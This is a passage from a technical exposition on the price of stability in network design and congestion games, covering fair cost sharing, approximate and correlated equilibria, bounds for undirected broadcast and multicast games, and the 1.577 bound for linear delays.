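No factor below 2 makes the optimum stable in every game. Suppose ten drivers choose between a slow road, with a delay of 18.9 times its number of users, and a fast road, with a delay equal to its number of users. The optimum puts one driver on the slow road, for a total delay of 18.9 + 81 = 99.9. That driver could cut their delay from 18.9 to 10 by switching, a factor of 1.89. In larger versions of the example, the factor approaches 2. But if the driver switches, the total rises only to 100, so the example shows that some loss remains but not that it is large.

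In the traffic model with tiny users and linear delays, the price of stability and the price of anarchy are both 4/3 when drivers respond to any gain. If drivers switch routes only when doing so cuts their delay by more than a factor of 1.5, the price of stability falls to at most 1.07, while the price of anarchy rises to 2.4.

Fair cost sharing can require much more tolerance. In *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Network Design*, Albers and Lenzner asked how large a saving players must be willing to ignore to stay in the optimal network. They point out that the known way to reach a good equilibrium starts from the optimum, so players who have reached the optimum might as well stay there.

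If links work in both directions and all n players have the same destination, a factor of H(n) is always enough, and some networks need it. In one such network, a chain of n links, each costing 1, leads to the destination, with a player at the start of each link. The farthest player pays for the first link alone, splits the second with one other player, and so on, for a total of H(n). If it also has a direct link to the destination that costs slightly more than 1, it can cut its cost by a factor of almost H(n) by switching.

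With one-way links, no fixed factor is enough. Suppose the second link in the chain costs 200 and the others are free. The first two players split this link and pay 100 each, although the first player could take its direct link for about 1. The optimum includes the expensive link because the second player has no other route. If the links worked in both directions, the second player could go back one step and use the first player's direct link, and the optimal network would leave out the expensive link.

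### Trading stability for cost

A designer may be content with a network that is close to optimal. For players of unequal weight, Chen and Roughgarden calculated how much tolerance this requires. Let the smallest weight be 1, the largest w_max and the total W, and suppose that players ignore savings up to a factor of f. If f is at least 2 · log₂(e · (1 + w_max)), where e is about 2.718, then some stable outcome costs at most

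1 + 2 · log₂(1 + W) / f

times the optimum.

The proof uses an approximate potential, the sum over all links of p_e · log₂(1 + W_e), where p_e is the link's price and W_e is the total weight of its users. At the optimum, this sum is at most log₂(1 + W) times the optimal cost. Players start at the optimum and move only when they can cut their own costs by more than a factor of f.

Suppose a player's move brings into use new links with a total price of A. The player pays for these links in full, so it pays at least A after the move and paid at least f · A before. Chen and Roughgarden show that each such move lowers the approximate potential by at least half of what the player was paying, which is at least f · A/2. The potential never falls below zero, so all the new links together cost at most 2 · log₂(1 + W)/f times the optimum.

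For 1,000 players of equal weight, the bound is about 5 if they ignore savings up to a factor of 5, about 3 for a factor of 10, and about 2 for a factor of 20. With no tolerance, the H(k) bound is about 7.5. A user with a tolerance factor of 10 would pass up a 90% saving, so few designers could count on tolerance alone to keep the cost near the optimum in the worst case.

Chen and Roughgarden also constructed games with unequal weights in which, in every outcome, some player can cut its cost by a factor of order log w_max / log log w_max. Their theorem requires a tolerance of order log w_max, which is only slightly larger.

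### Private recommendations and repeated play

A designer may also be able to do more than make a single public proposal. In the game of Chicken, a mediator who gives each driver a private recommendation can achieve a higher expected total payoff than any Nash equilibrium. The recommendations must be private because a driver who knew that both had been told to swerve would go straight.

*On the Value of Correlation* (2012) distinguishes the payoff such a mediator can recover from the payoff only enforcement can recover. The mediation value of a game is the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium divided by the highest in a Nash equilibrium, including mixed ones. The enforcement value is the optimal total divided by the highest total in a correlated equilibrium. The product of the two is the price of stability. In Aumann's version of Chicken, the best Nash equilibrium yields a total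 of 6, the best correlated equilibrium 20/3, and the optimum 8, so the mediator closes a third of the gap between 6 and 8. The mediation value is 10/9, the enforcement value 6/5, and the price of stability 4/3.

Chen and Roughgarden recommend correlated equilibria over mixed ones for proposals about networks. Holding players to the outcome of a mixed equilibrium might require a contract. They argue that if contracts are available, it is more realistic to build a near-optimal network and have the players with low costs compensate those with high costs. Correlated equilibria are also probably easier to analyse.

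The benefit of private recommendations varies between games. *Extreme Equilibria* (2026) notes that examples where correlation raises the total payoff have come largely from specific economic settings. *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) proves an upper bound of 1.6 on the price of stability for both Nash and correlated equilibria in congestion games with linear delays. Some games come close to this bound even with correlation. In the examples with a ratio of 1.577, each player has one strategy that minimizes its cost whatever the others do, so no recommendation can persuade it to choose another.

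Repetition gives players a different reason to accept a proposal, because the others can respond later to a defection. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma above rent their links by the month, and after each month the arrangement continues with probability q. The designer proposes that each player use the other's link until somebody defects, and that both use their private links from then on. A defector saves 0.5 in the first month and pays 1 more in every later month. The expected number of later months is q/(1 − q), so defecting doesn't reduce a player's expected total cost if q is at least 1/3. The optimum is then part of an equilibrium, and the price of stability falls from 1.25 to 1. Using the private links every month is still an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy remains 1.25.

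Neither secrecy nor repetition helps in the original four-player network, where every player has a private path. Player 4's private path costs less than the smallest possible share of the common path, so no recommendation or threat can keep player 4 on the common path. The same reasoning then applies to players 3, 2 and 1 in turn. With k players, the ratio still approaches H(k).

### The cost of stability in coalitional games

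The similar term "cost of stability" refers to an amount of money, not a ratio. It comes from the theory of coalitional games, in which players form groups and divide what each group earns or has to pay. The core of such a game is the set of divisions that give no subgroup a reason to leave, and in some games it is empty. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) considers an outside party who offers the players a payment on condition that they all stay together. The cost of stability is the smallest payment that leaves no subgroup with a reason to leave.

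The idea applies to networks whose users can offer any amount towards any link, as in Anshelevich and colleagues' 2003 paper. Hoefer (2010), in *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games*, connected the strong equilibria of such games with the core and proved that every strong equilibrium is optimal. But a game may have no strong equilibrium. In an example from Epstein and colleagues, three players can all use a link that costs 3, and any two of them can use a link that costs slightly less than 2, say 1.9. No matter how the three divide the cost of 3, some pair pays at least 2 and would save money by buying a link for 1.9.

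If an outsider contributes 0.15, the players have to raise only 2.85. They can pay 0.95 each, and no pair gains by leaving. With a smaller contribution, some pair would pay more than 1.9, so the cost of stability is 0.15. The price of stability in the same network is 1, because if each player pays 1 towards the link that costs 3, none can do better by leaving alone.

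## Undirected networks and the limits of the potential argument

In a fair cost-sharing game with n players, the price of stability is at most H(n), and some networks of one-way links come arbitrarily close to this bound. Many real links, such as cables, carry traffic both ways, and a network of such links is called undirected. Rosenthal's potential also applies to undirected networks, so H(n) is still an upper bound. But the worst undirected network found so far has a price of stability of about 2.245, and nobody knows whether the ratio can grow without limit as n increases.

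### Why two-way links help

The four-player example with private paths depends on one-way links. If the free links to the junction work both ways, all four players can share player 4's path, which costs 1/4, and pay 1/16 each. This outcome is both an equilibrium and the new optimum, so the price of stability falls from about 2.08 to 1.

To stop the players from visiting each other, we could put a price of 1 on each link to the junction and add 1 to the price of each private path. The players then leave the shared path one by one as before and pay 6.08 in total. But these prices also raise the optimum to just over 5, because it uses all four links to the junction, so the ratio is only about 1.22.

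In an undirected network, a player can travel to a neighbour's starting point and follow that neighbour's path from there. If the two have the same destination, the player pays at equilibrium no more than the neighbour's cost plus the cost of reaching the neighbour. The better bounds for undirected networks rely on such comparisons.

### Two players

Anshelevich and colleagues found the worst case for two players with a common destination S. Player 1 starts at A and player 2 at B. The links from A to S and from B to S cost 2 each, and the link between A and B costs 1 + ε.

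The cheapest network consists of the link between A and B and one of the links to S, say the one from A, for a total of 3 + ε. Player 2 pays 1 + ε for the first link and half of 2 for the second, a total of 2 + ε, so it switches to its direct link, which costs 2. Both players now use their direct links, for a total of 4, and neither gains by routing through the other's node. If both players took the indirect route, each would pay more than 2.5 and could pay 1 by switching to its direct link. The only equilibrium therefore costs 4, and the price of stability approaches 4/3 as ε approaches 0.

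The potential argument alone gives H(2) = 3/2 for two players, which leaves room for a worse example. Anshelevich and colleagues rule it out with a second inequality. Start at the optimum and let the players make improving moves until they reach an equilibrium. At the optimum, let x₁ be the total price of the links that only player 1 uses, x₂ the same for player 2, and x₃ the total price of the links they share. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the same totals at the equilibrium. The potential never rises, so

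y₁ + y₂ + 3/2 · y₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 3/2 · x₃.

At the equilibrium, player 1 could also travel over the optimal network to player 2's starting point and then follow player 2's path. The first part costs at most x₁ + x₂, and the second costs half the price of player 2's links, or y₂/2 + y₃/2. Player 1 now pays y₁ + y₃/2 and can't gain by switching, so

y₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + y₂/2.

The same holds with the players exchanged. Adding the two versions gives

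y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4 · (x₁ + x₂).

Now add 8/3 of the potential inequality to 1/3 of this one. The result is

3 · (y₁ + y₂) + 4 · y₃ ≤ 4 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃),

so the equilibrium costs at most 4/3 of the optimum. In the triangle, both inequalities are nearly equalities. The potential inequality also holds for one-way links, but player 1's detour may require travelling against the direction of player 2's route.

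Christodoulou, Chung and colleagues (2009), in *On the Price of Stability for Undirected Network Design*, proved that 4/3 is also the worst case for two players with different destinations. The exact worst case for three players is unknown. Disser, Feldmann and colleagues (2012), in *Improving the H(k)-Bound on the Price of Stability*, found a game with a ratio of 1.571, and the best known upper bound, by Bilò and Bove, is 1.634. With one-way links, the worst case for three players is H(3), or about 1.833.

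### Broadcast, multicast and general games

Researchers distinguish three kinds of undirected game. In a broadcast game, all players want to connect to the same node, the source, and every other node has a player. A multicast game also has a single source, but some nodes may have no player. In a general game, each player has its own pair of nodes to connect. Every broadcast game is a multicast game, and every multicast game is a general game. An upper bound on the price of stability for general games therefore applies to the other two kinds, as does a lower bound for broadcast games.

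Undirected games with a high price of stability are hard to construct. Fiat and colleagues found a broadcast game with a ratio of 12/7, or about 1.714, in 2006. Christodoulou, Chung and colleagues then raised the record for general games to 42/23, or about 1.826, with a tower of many levels and three columns. At each level, a horizontal link costing slightly more than 6 connects the left and middle columns, and another costing slightly more than 5 connects the middle and right columns. The vertical links from one level to the next cost 12 in the left column and 15 in each of the other two. For each vertical link, there is a player who wants to connect its two ends.

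The cheapest network uses all the horizontal links but only the left column, at a cost of about 6 + 5 + 12 = 23 per level. Inside the tower, players would accept this network because they share the horizontal links with players from the levels above and below. A player from the right column pays about 12 there, compared with 15 for its own vertical link. On the bottom level, there are no players from below to share with, so the same route costs about 16 and the player switches to its own link. The player one level up then has one fewer player to share with, so its cost rises to slightly above 15 and it switches too. This continues up the tower, and the players in the middle column then switch in the same way. In the only equilibrium, everyone uses their own vertical link, at a cost of 12 + 15 + 15 = 42 per level.

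*Improved Lower Bounds on the Price of Stability of Undirected Network Design Games* (Bilò, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) gives the best known lower bounds. A recursive construction yields 348/155 (about 2.245) for general games. The bounds are 20/11 (about 1.818) for broadcast games and 1.862 for multicast games.

The upper bounds have fallen fastest for broadcast games. Fiat and colleagues proved a bound of O(log log n) in 2006. *Improved Bounds on the Price of Stability in Network Cost Sharing Games* (Lee and Ligett, 2013) lowered it to O(log log log n), and *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design* (Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli, 2013) proved a constant bound the same year. For multicast games, the best bound comes from *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (Li, 2008). For general games, Disser and colleagues made the first improvement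 on H(n), and *An H(n/2) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani, 2014) made a larger one.

| Kind of game | Upper bounds on the price of stability | Highest known ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | order log log n (Fiat and colleagues, 2006); order log log log n (Lee and Ligett, 2013); constant (Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli, 2013) | 1.818 |
| Multicast | H(n) (Anshelevich and colleagues, 2004); order log n / log log n (Li, 2008) | 1.862 |
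| General | H(n) (Anshelevich and colleagues, 2004); slightly below H(n) (Disser and colleagues, 2012); close to H(n/2) for large n (Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2014) | 2.245 |

Even general games can have a tight bound on the price of stability if the shape of the network is restricted. Fanelli and colleagues proved that the price of stability is at most 3/2 on a ring, which has the fewest links of any network that stays connected when one link fails. *Multicast Network Design Game on a Ring* (2015) describes this bound as tight.

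A ring with four links shows how the ratio can approach 3/2. Suppose three links cost 2 each and the fourth costs 2.9, and each link has a player who wants to connect its ends. The optimum leaves out the fourth link and costs 6. The fourth player must then use the other three links, sharing each with one other player, and pays 3. Its own link costs only 2.9, so it switches. The only equilibrium uses all four links and costs 8.9, for a ratio of about 1.48. The ratio approaches 3/2 as the cost of the fourth link approaches 3 from below.

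### Links with few users and links with many

Li's proof for multicast games combines the potential with a comparison of neighbours. The proof starts with an equilibrium that players reach from the optimum by improving moves. The optimal network is a tree, so a closed walk around it can visit every player and use each link twice. The distances between consecutive players on this walk therefore add up to at most twice the optimal cost.

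Let i and j be consecutive players, and let d be the distance between them. At the equilibrium, their paths to the source run separately for a while and then merge. Player i could travel to j and follow j's path. On a separate link of price c with f users, j pays c/f, and i would pay c/(f + 1) after joining. Neither player gains by joining the other. When we add the two conditions, each separate link contributes the difference between these two shares, so

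Σ c / (f · (f + 1)) ≤ 2 · d, over the separate links of both players.

Adding this up over the whole walk gives at most 4 times the optimum on the right. Every link in the equilibrium tree has players on both sides, so a closed walk that visits all of them crosses it at least twice. Therefore

Σ c / (f · (f + 1)) ≤ 2 · C(optimum), over all links in the equilibrium.

This limits the total price of links with few users. For example, links with a single user contribute half their price to the sum, so together they cost at most 4 times the optimum.

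The potential limits the total price of links with many users, because it counts the price of a link with f users H(f) times. Li chooses a number m so that links with at least m users make up at least half of the equilibrium's cost, and so do links with at most m users. The potential then bounds the equilibrium's cost by 2 · H(n)/H(m) times the optimum, and the neighbour comparison bounds it by 4 · m · (m + 1) times the optimum. The first bound falls as m grows and the second rises, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are roughly equal. This happens when m is of order √(log n / log log n), which gives a bound of order log n / log log n.

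With the constants in this proof, the guarantee improves on H(n) only in enormous games. If m is 3, for example, the first bound is slightly above H(n) and the second is 48, so the guarantee is better than H(n) only when H(n) exceeds 48, which takes more than 10²⁰ players. Li's result matters for how the ratio grows with the number of players, but a designer with a million users would still use the H(n) bound or one of the improvements on it.

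### Improvements for general games

Players in a general game may share no source or destination, so a player who visits a neighbour must also get back from the neighbour's destination to its own. Disser and colleagues analyse this detour by placing the players in an order and comparing each player's path with those of the players before and after it. Their bound is 4/3 for two players, but for ten it is only about 0.0005 below H(10), because the improvement, as a fraction of H(n), shrinks in proportion to 1/n⁴.

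Mamageishvili and colleagues compare whole outcomes instead of single moves. They start with an equilibrium that has the lowest potential, and first consider the case where some link in the optimal network serves every player. For each player i, they construct an outcome in which everyone travels over the optimal network to i's starting point, follows i's equilibrium path, and then returns over the optimal network to their own destination. None of these n outcomes can have a lower potential than the equilibrium.

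Suppose a link has l users at the optimum. If i is one of them, the n − l other players use the link in i's imaginary outcome, because they have to cross it to reach i's route. If i isn't one of them, the l original users do. On average over all i, the link's price therefore counts

[l · H(n − l) + (n − l) · H(l)] / n

times. This is largest when l is n/2, where it equals H(n/2). In the original proof, the worst case was a link that all n players share, which counts H(n) times. Here such a link doesn't count at all, because everyone uses i's equilibrium path in place of it.

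With 1,000 players and a link that serves everyone, the formula gives about 6.98 instead of 7.49. The full proof must also account for the cost of i's path and for optimal networks without a common link. It gives a bound of H(n/2) + ε for any positive ε when n is large enough. For large n, H(n/2) is only about 0.69 below H(n), so the bound still grows logarithmically.

### The equilibrium of least potential

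All these upper bounds for multicast and general games also apply to the equilibrium with the lowest potential, so none of them can be lower than that equilibrium's ratio to the optimum. This equilibrium is convenient to bound because its potential is at most the optimum's, but it may not be the best equilibrium.

The earlier example in which players 3 and 4 defect together shows that the best equilibrium may not minimise the potential. The price of stability there is 1, because the optimum, in which all four players share a path that costs 1.12, is an equilibrium. Its potential is 1.12 · H(4), or about 2.33. If everyone moves to the other paths, which cost 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and players 3 and 4 share the last one, the total cost rises to 2 but the potential falls to 1 + 1/2 + 3/4 = 2.25. A link adds more to the potential when more players use it, so minimising the potential favours outcomes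 with less sharing.

The example uses one-way links, but the same thing happens in undirected networks. Disser and colleagues built a three-player game in which the optimum is an equilibrium, but the equilibrium of least potential costs 1.634 times as much. This equals Bilò and Bove's upper bound for three players, so proving a smaller upper bound requires considering a different equilibrium. For multicast games on a ring, *Improved Bounds on Equilibria Solutions in the Network Design Game* (2017) proves that the price of stability is at most 4/3. A triangle with links costing 2, 2 and 1 + ε approaches this bound. The equilibrium of least potential, however, can cost nearly twice the optimum.

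Kawase and Makino showed that, even in broadcast games with n players, the equilibrium of least potential can cost of order √(log log n) times the optimum, though never more than order √(log n) times. The lower figure grows extremely slowly and, without its constant factor, is about 1.6 for a million players and 2.3 for 10¹⁰⁰. But it eventually exceeds any fixed number, so a bound on the equilibrium of least potential can't prove that the price of stability is bounded by a constant. Kawase's master's thesis, on minimising the potential in network design games, also considers networks where several players may start at the same node, in which the ratio can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of nodes.

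Kawase and Makino's result implies that proving a constant bound requires a way to find a better equilibrium than the one that minimises the potential. The potential is still useful for showing that sequences of improving moves end, and some noisy learning processes favour outcomes where it is low.

### Homogenisation and absorption

Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli start from the optimal tree of a broadcast game and schedule the players' moves so that few expensive links outside the tree remain. Every step lowers the potential, so the process ends at an equilibrium, but not necessarily the one with the lowest potential.

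The argument builds on an idea from Fiat and colleagues called absorption. Suppose player p switches to a path that begins with a new link outside the optimal tree, and the link costs w. At first p pays all of w, but anyone who joins would pay at most w/2 for the link. Players within distance w/4 of p along the tree can therefore travel to p and follow its path, which lowers the potential. The players who join p give up any new links at the start of their own paths.

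New links of similar price therefore can't remain close together. A closed walk around the optimal tree has length twice the optimum, so it can hold at most 8 · C(optimum)/w links that are at least w/4 apart. If each costs about w, together they cost at most about 8 times the optimum. This bound applies to each price level separately, so the bound on the total cost grows with the number of levels.

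Bilò and colleagues noticed that a new link can attract players from much farther away. Suppose every link in the optimal tree costs 1. In a broadcast game, each node on the way to the source has its own player, so each link has at least one more user than the link before it. A player pays at most 1 for the first link, 1/2 for the second, and so on. Two players who are d links apart therefore differ in cost by at most H(d). If w is 20, an allowance of w/4 = 5 covers only 5 links at full price, but H(d) stays below 5 for up to 82 links. This distance grows exponentially with w, so expensive new links are far enough apart that their total cost over all price levels is at most a constant times the optimum.

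This estimate of cost differences holds in the optimal tree but may fail once players start changing paths. Homogenisation restores a slightly weaker version. If each tree link has price 1, an outcome is homogeneous when the costs of any two players d links apart in the optimal tree differ by at most 2 · H(d)².

Suppose that players 1, 2, ..., d + 1 lie along a path in the tree, and that player 1 pays much more than player d + 1. Let δ_j be the amount by which player j's cost exceeds that of player j + 1. Suppose the first i players travel along the tree to player i + 1 and then follow its path. For each j ≤ i, players 1 to j each save δ_j, so the total saving before counting the cost of the tree links is δ₁ + 2δ₂ + ... + iδ_i.

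The j-th tree link gains j users, who add at most H(j) to the potential. Bilò and colleagues allow for the same amount again, because early movers can lower what later movers were already paying. If no such group move lowers the potential, then for every i,

δ₁ + 2δ₂ + ... + iδ_i ≤ 2 · [H(1) + H(2) + ... + H(i)].

Multiply each inequality by 1/(i · (i + 1)), except the last, which we multiply by 1/d. Adding them all up gives

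δ₁ + δ₂ + ... + δ_d ≤ 2 · [H(1)/1 + H(2)/2 + ... + H(d)/d] ≤ 2 · H(d)².

The left side is the difference in cost between the first player and the last. So if two players' costs differ by more than this, some group move lowers the potential while adding only links from the optimal tree.

After p adds a new link, the algorithm homogenises the costs of the players around p. Let W be the price of the new link, rounded down to a power of 64. The neighbourhood is small enough that its other members then differ in cost by at most W/7. There are two cases:

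- If some neighbour pays more than 2W/7 less than p, then p gains by going to the next player on the way to that neighbour and following its path. The new link disappears.
- Otherwise, every neighbour pays at least p's cost minus 2W/7. The algorithm then lets p absorb them. A neighbour who joins pays at least W/2 less for the new link than p was paying, and at most W/14 to reach p. Earlier movers may have reduced the neighbour's old cost by another W/14. The neighbour still saves at least W · (1/2 − 2/7 − 1/14 − 1/14) = W/14.

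The proof shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that players would reach it on their own. In homogenisation, a group moves together, and some of its members may lose by moving even though the potential falls. The constant is also very large, because one step of the accounting allows new links that cost 2 · 64² = 8,192 times the optimum. The older bound, H(n), is smaller than this for any realistic number of players, so it still gives a designer a better guarantee. Bilò and colleagues, who published a journal version in 2020, showed that the ratio in broadcast games cannot grow without limit, but its exact maximum remains unknown.

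### Nodes without players

The same question remains open for multicast games. As of December 2026, Li's bound still appears to be the best for undirected networks of any shape, and the highest known ratio is 1.862.

The difficulty is that players may switch to routes through player-free nodes outside the optimal tree. Such a node has no tree distance to any player, so if a new link starts there, the proof can't use tree distances to determine which players the link should absorb.

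Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi (2016), in *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games*, solved this for networks with no link between two player-free nodes. In these networks, the cheapest link from a player-free node always leads to a player. They use this link to attach the node to the tree if it costs at most about 1/64 as much as the first link on the node's current route to the source. The set of attached nodes changes as players move, but the extended tree never costs more than a constant times the optimum. Homogenisation and absorption can therefore use distances in the extended tree. They account separately for new links at nodes that don't qualify, and again get a constant bound.

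If two player-free nodes can be neighbours, a node's cheapest link may lead to another node outside the tree. Freeman and colleagues consider a changing tree a promising approach for multicast games in general, but their proof that its cost stays bounded relies on the assumption that no two player-free nodes are neighbours.

A constant bound also holds for multicast games in which every two nodes have a direct link that costs no more than any detour. Kawase showed that the price of stability of these games is at most twice the bound for broadcast games with the same number of players, which is constant. If the player-free nodes are removed, the cheapest tree connecting the remaining nodes costs at most twice the original optimum, and the game on these nodes is a broadcast game. Its equilibria remain stable when the removed nodes are restored, because a player who switched to a path through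 one of them would pay the full cost of two links, which is at least the cost of the direct link between their other ends. This argument does not cover other networks, where the only route between two players may run through player-free nodes and other players may share parts of it.

Lee and Ligett provide some evidence that the ratio is constant for all multicast games. They consider players who must pay for their whole new path alone after defecting. In a go-it-alone equilibrium, no player gains by defecting on these terms. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, but so do some other outcomes. In Epstein and colleagues' two-player example, cooperation is a go-it-alone equilibrium because each player pays 4 and would have to pay at least 5 after defecting.

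In a go-it-alone equilibrium, no player would gain by switching to a new path and paying its full cost. Lee and Ligett proved that every multicast game has such an equilibrium costing at most a constant times the optimum. In the known games with a high price of stability, every low-cost outcome has a player who would gain by switching even at full cost, so games of this kind can't have a price of stability above Lee and Ligett's constant. In a multicast game with a higher price of stability, some low-cost outcome would have to be a go-it-alone equilibrium but become unstable once players who switch can share the cost of links with those who stay.

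## Congestion games in which sharing causes delay

Each user of a road or a busy server makes the others worse off, unlike on a link with fair cost sharing. The loss at equilibrium comes from players crowding onto the same resource. For finitely many players and linear delays, the price of stability is exactly 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577. The price of anarchy for these games is 5/2, as Christodoulou and Koutsoupias showed in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*.

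### What the potential alone gives

Suppose a resource has a delay of a · n + b when n players use it, where a and b are not negative. Its users have a total delay of a · n² + b · n. Its term in Rosenthal's potential is

(a + b) + (2a + b) + ... + (na + b) = ½ · (a · n² + b · n) + ½ · (a + b) · n.

The first part is half the resource's social cost. The second part is never negative and never more than the first, because n is at most n². The potential therefore lies between half the social cost and all of it, so the price of stability is at most 2 by the general form of the potential argument. No game reaches 2, because that would require crowded resources at the equilibrium, where the potential is close to half the social cost, and at most one user per resource at the optimum, where the potential equals the social cost. Some player would then gain by switching back to its optimal resources,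 so the supposed equilibrium would not be one.

### Adding the equilibrium condition

To use this fact, let s be the equilibrium of least potential and s* the optimum, and let n_e and o_e be the numbers of users of resource e in s and s*. For simplicity, let each resource's delay equal its number of users. As in the proof of the 5/2 bound, no player gains by switching to its optimal resources, each of which would then have at most n_e + 1 users. Adding up over all players gives the equilibrium inequality

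Σ n_e² ≤ Σ o_e · (n_e + 1).

The potential at the equilibrium is at most the potential at the optimum, which gives

Σ n_e² ≤ Σ (o_e² + o_e − n_e).

The first inequality alone gives a bound of 5/2, and the second alone gives 2. In their paper on correlated equilibria, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias weighted the two equally and obtained their bound of 1.6. They also constructed games whose ratio approaches 1.577. Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2006) closed the small gap between these bounds in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* by choosing better weights. The journal version, Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2010), contains the full proof.

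Multiply the potential inequality by γ = 2√3 − 3, or about 0.464, and the equilibrium inequality by 1 − γ. Their sum is

Σ n_e² ≤ Σ [γ · o_e² + (1 − γ) · n_e · o_e + o_e − γ · n_e].

For any whole numbers n_e and o_e, the expression in brackets is at most 0.072 · n_e² + 1.464 · o_e², with the coefficients rounded. Therefore

0.928 · C(s) ≤ 1.464 · C(s*),

and the ratio is at most 1.577. This step relies on players being indivisible. With no users at the equilibrium and half a user at the optimum, for example, the expression in brackets would be 0.616 and its supposed limit only 0.366.

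Bilò (2011), in *A Unifying Tool for Bounding the Quality of Non-Cooperative Solutions*, explains how to find such weights systematically. Fix the equilibrium and the optimum, and look for the delay functions that make the equilibrium as expensive as possible while keeping it stable. This is a linear program, and the weights on the inequalities are the variables of its dual. The dual also indicates what a worst-case game must look like, because the bound is tight only if nearly every resource makes the last inequality an equality or close to one. Apart from unused resources, there are three such kinds:

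- resources with one user at the optimum and none at the equilibrium
- resources with one user at each
- very busy resources with about 3.73 times as many users at the equilibrium as at the optimum.

### A game that approaches 1.577

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis built a game from these three kinds of resource. In one version, a central resource has a delay equal to its number of users, and 37 players must use it. Another 100 players each choose between a central option, which includes that resource, and a private option, which includes a resource of their own with a delay slightly above 87.5.

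Both options also include connecting resources. For every ordered pair of these 100 players, one connecting resource belongs to the first player's central option and the second player's private option, so each option includes 99 of them. The delay of a connecting resource is half its number of users.

Suppose k of the other 99 players have chosen the central option. A player who also chooses it has a delay of

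(k + 38) + ½ · 99 + ½ · (99 − k) = 137 + k/2.

With the private option, the delay is slightly more than

87.5 + ½ · (99 + k) = 137 + k/2.

The central option is slightly better whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium has all 100 players choosing it. Without the connecting resources, the central option would become less attractive as more players chose it, and players would stop switching to it.

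The optimal total delay is about 15,069, reached when everyone uses the private option. Each player who switches barely reduces their own delay but adds about 86.5 to the total. After 100 switches the total is 23,719, about 1.574 times the optimum. This ratio approaches 1.577 in larger games with the same proportions.

Players who barely gain by switching also appear in the worst cases for the price of anarchy. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) studies games with incentives such as tolls. It proves that in the worst games, whatever margin of preference is required for stability, players are indifferent between their equilibrium choices and their optimal ones. Counting only equilibria that players prefer by some margin can therefore lower the price of anarchy. This restriction can't lower the price of stability of a game that still has such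 an equilibrium, because it only removes candidates for the best equilibrium.

The figure of 1.577 also depends on defining social cost as the sum of the players' delays. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias showed that if social cost is instead the largest delay of any player, the price of stability for linear delays grows in proportion to the square root of the number of players, as the price of anarchy does.

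### Players who start from the same point

When all players start from the same node of a network, the worst-case price of stability for linear delays falls to 4/3, even if their destinations differ. Anshelevich and colleagues proved this upper bound, and an example from Caragiannis and colleagues shows it is tight. Two players choose between a server with a delay of 2 + ε per user and a server with a delay of 1 per user. If they split, the total delay is 3 + ε, but the player on the slow server can cut its delay to 2 by switching. The only equilibrium has both players on the fast server, for a total delay of 4.

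The proof uses the equilibrium of least potential. Let D(v) be the smallest rise in potential from sending one more player from the source to node v, if the other players may change routes to make room. Two players who meet at a node can swap the routes they took to get there, because both came from the source. This flexibility, which players with different starting points lack, gives the following inequality for every link from u to v with x users and delay d(x), where x is at least 1:

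d(x) ≤ D(v) − D(u) ≤ d(x + 1).

The right half holds because the extra player could reach v by going to u and then taking the link. For the left half, suppose the extra player goes to v and, from there, takes over the route of a player who uses the link. That player can then stop at u, which saves d(x).

Anshelevich and colleagues add a second link beside each link from u to v, with a fixed delay of D(v) − D(u), and allow players to split their traffic between routes. Neither change can increase the optimum's total delay. They show that in some optimum of the enlarged network, each pair of links carries the same total traffic as the original link does in equilibrium. Each pair is then a version of Pigou's two roads. For linear delays, the best split saves at most a quarter of the equilibrium delay, so the ratio is at most 4/3. For polynomial delays, the same argument gives the same bounds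 as for tiny users, such as 1.626 for degree 2.

The theorem also covers games in which each player picks one server from a list of permitted ones. We can draw such a game as a network with a link from the source to each server and links with no delay from each server to the players who may use it. Caragiannis and colleagues gave a different proof of the 4/3 bound for these games. They start from any assignment and let players move one at a time, always choosing someone on the slowest server that any player wants to leave. The process ends at an equilibrium whose total delay is at most 4/3 of the starting total. They also showed that the price of anarchy of these games is still 5/2, so restricting each player to one server improves the guarantee only for the best equilibrium.

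If all players start from the same node and delays never fall as use increases, the best equilibrium has a total delay no higher than the optimum for a game with two players in place of each original one. The proof also uses the numbers D(v). The equilibrium's total delay is at most the sum of D over the players' destinations. Raising the delay of each link from u to v to D(v) − D(u) whenever the link has no more users than at the equilibrium makes every route to a destination take at least as long as that destination's D. The doubled players then have a total delay of at least twice the sum. Raising the delays added at most the sum, so their total with the real delays is at least the sum.

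### A shared price and a steep delay

No such comparison is possible if players also share the price of building links. Anshelevich and colleagues give an example in which k players choose between two links. The first has no delay but costs 1 + ε to build, and its users split this price equally. The second costs nothing to build but gives each of its x users a delay of 1/(k − x + 1). A player's cost is its share of the price plus its delay.

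At the optimum, everyone uses the first link, for a total of 1 + ε. When x players are on the second link, each of the k − x players on the first link pays (1 + ε)/(k − x), but would have a delay of only 1/(k − x) after switching. So any player still on the first link wants to switch. The table shows this for four players and ε = 0.12.

| Players on the second link | Delay of each | Share of each player still on the first link | Total cost |
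|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.373 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.56 | 1.787 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 4 |

Each player saves exactly as much by switching as in the earlier network with private paths, where the total ended at 2.083. In that network, later departures did not affect players already on private paths, but here every new arrival slows those who switched before. The last arrival doubles their delay from 1/2 to 1.

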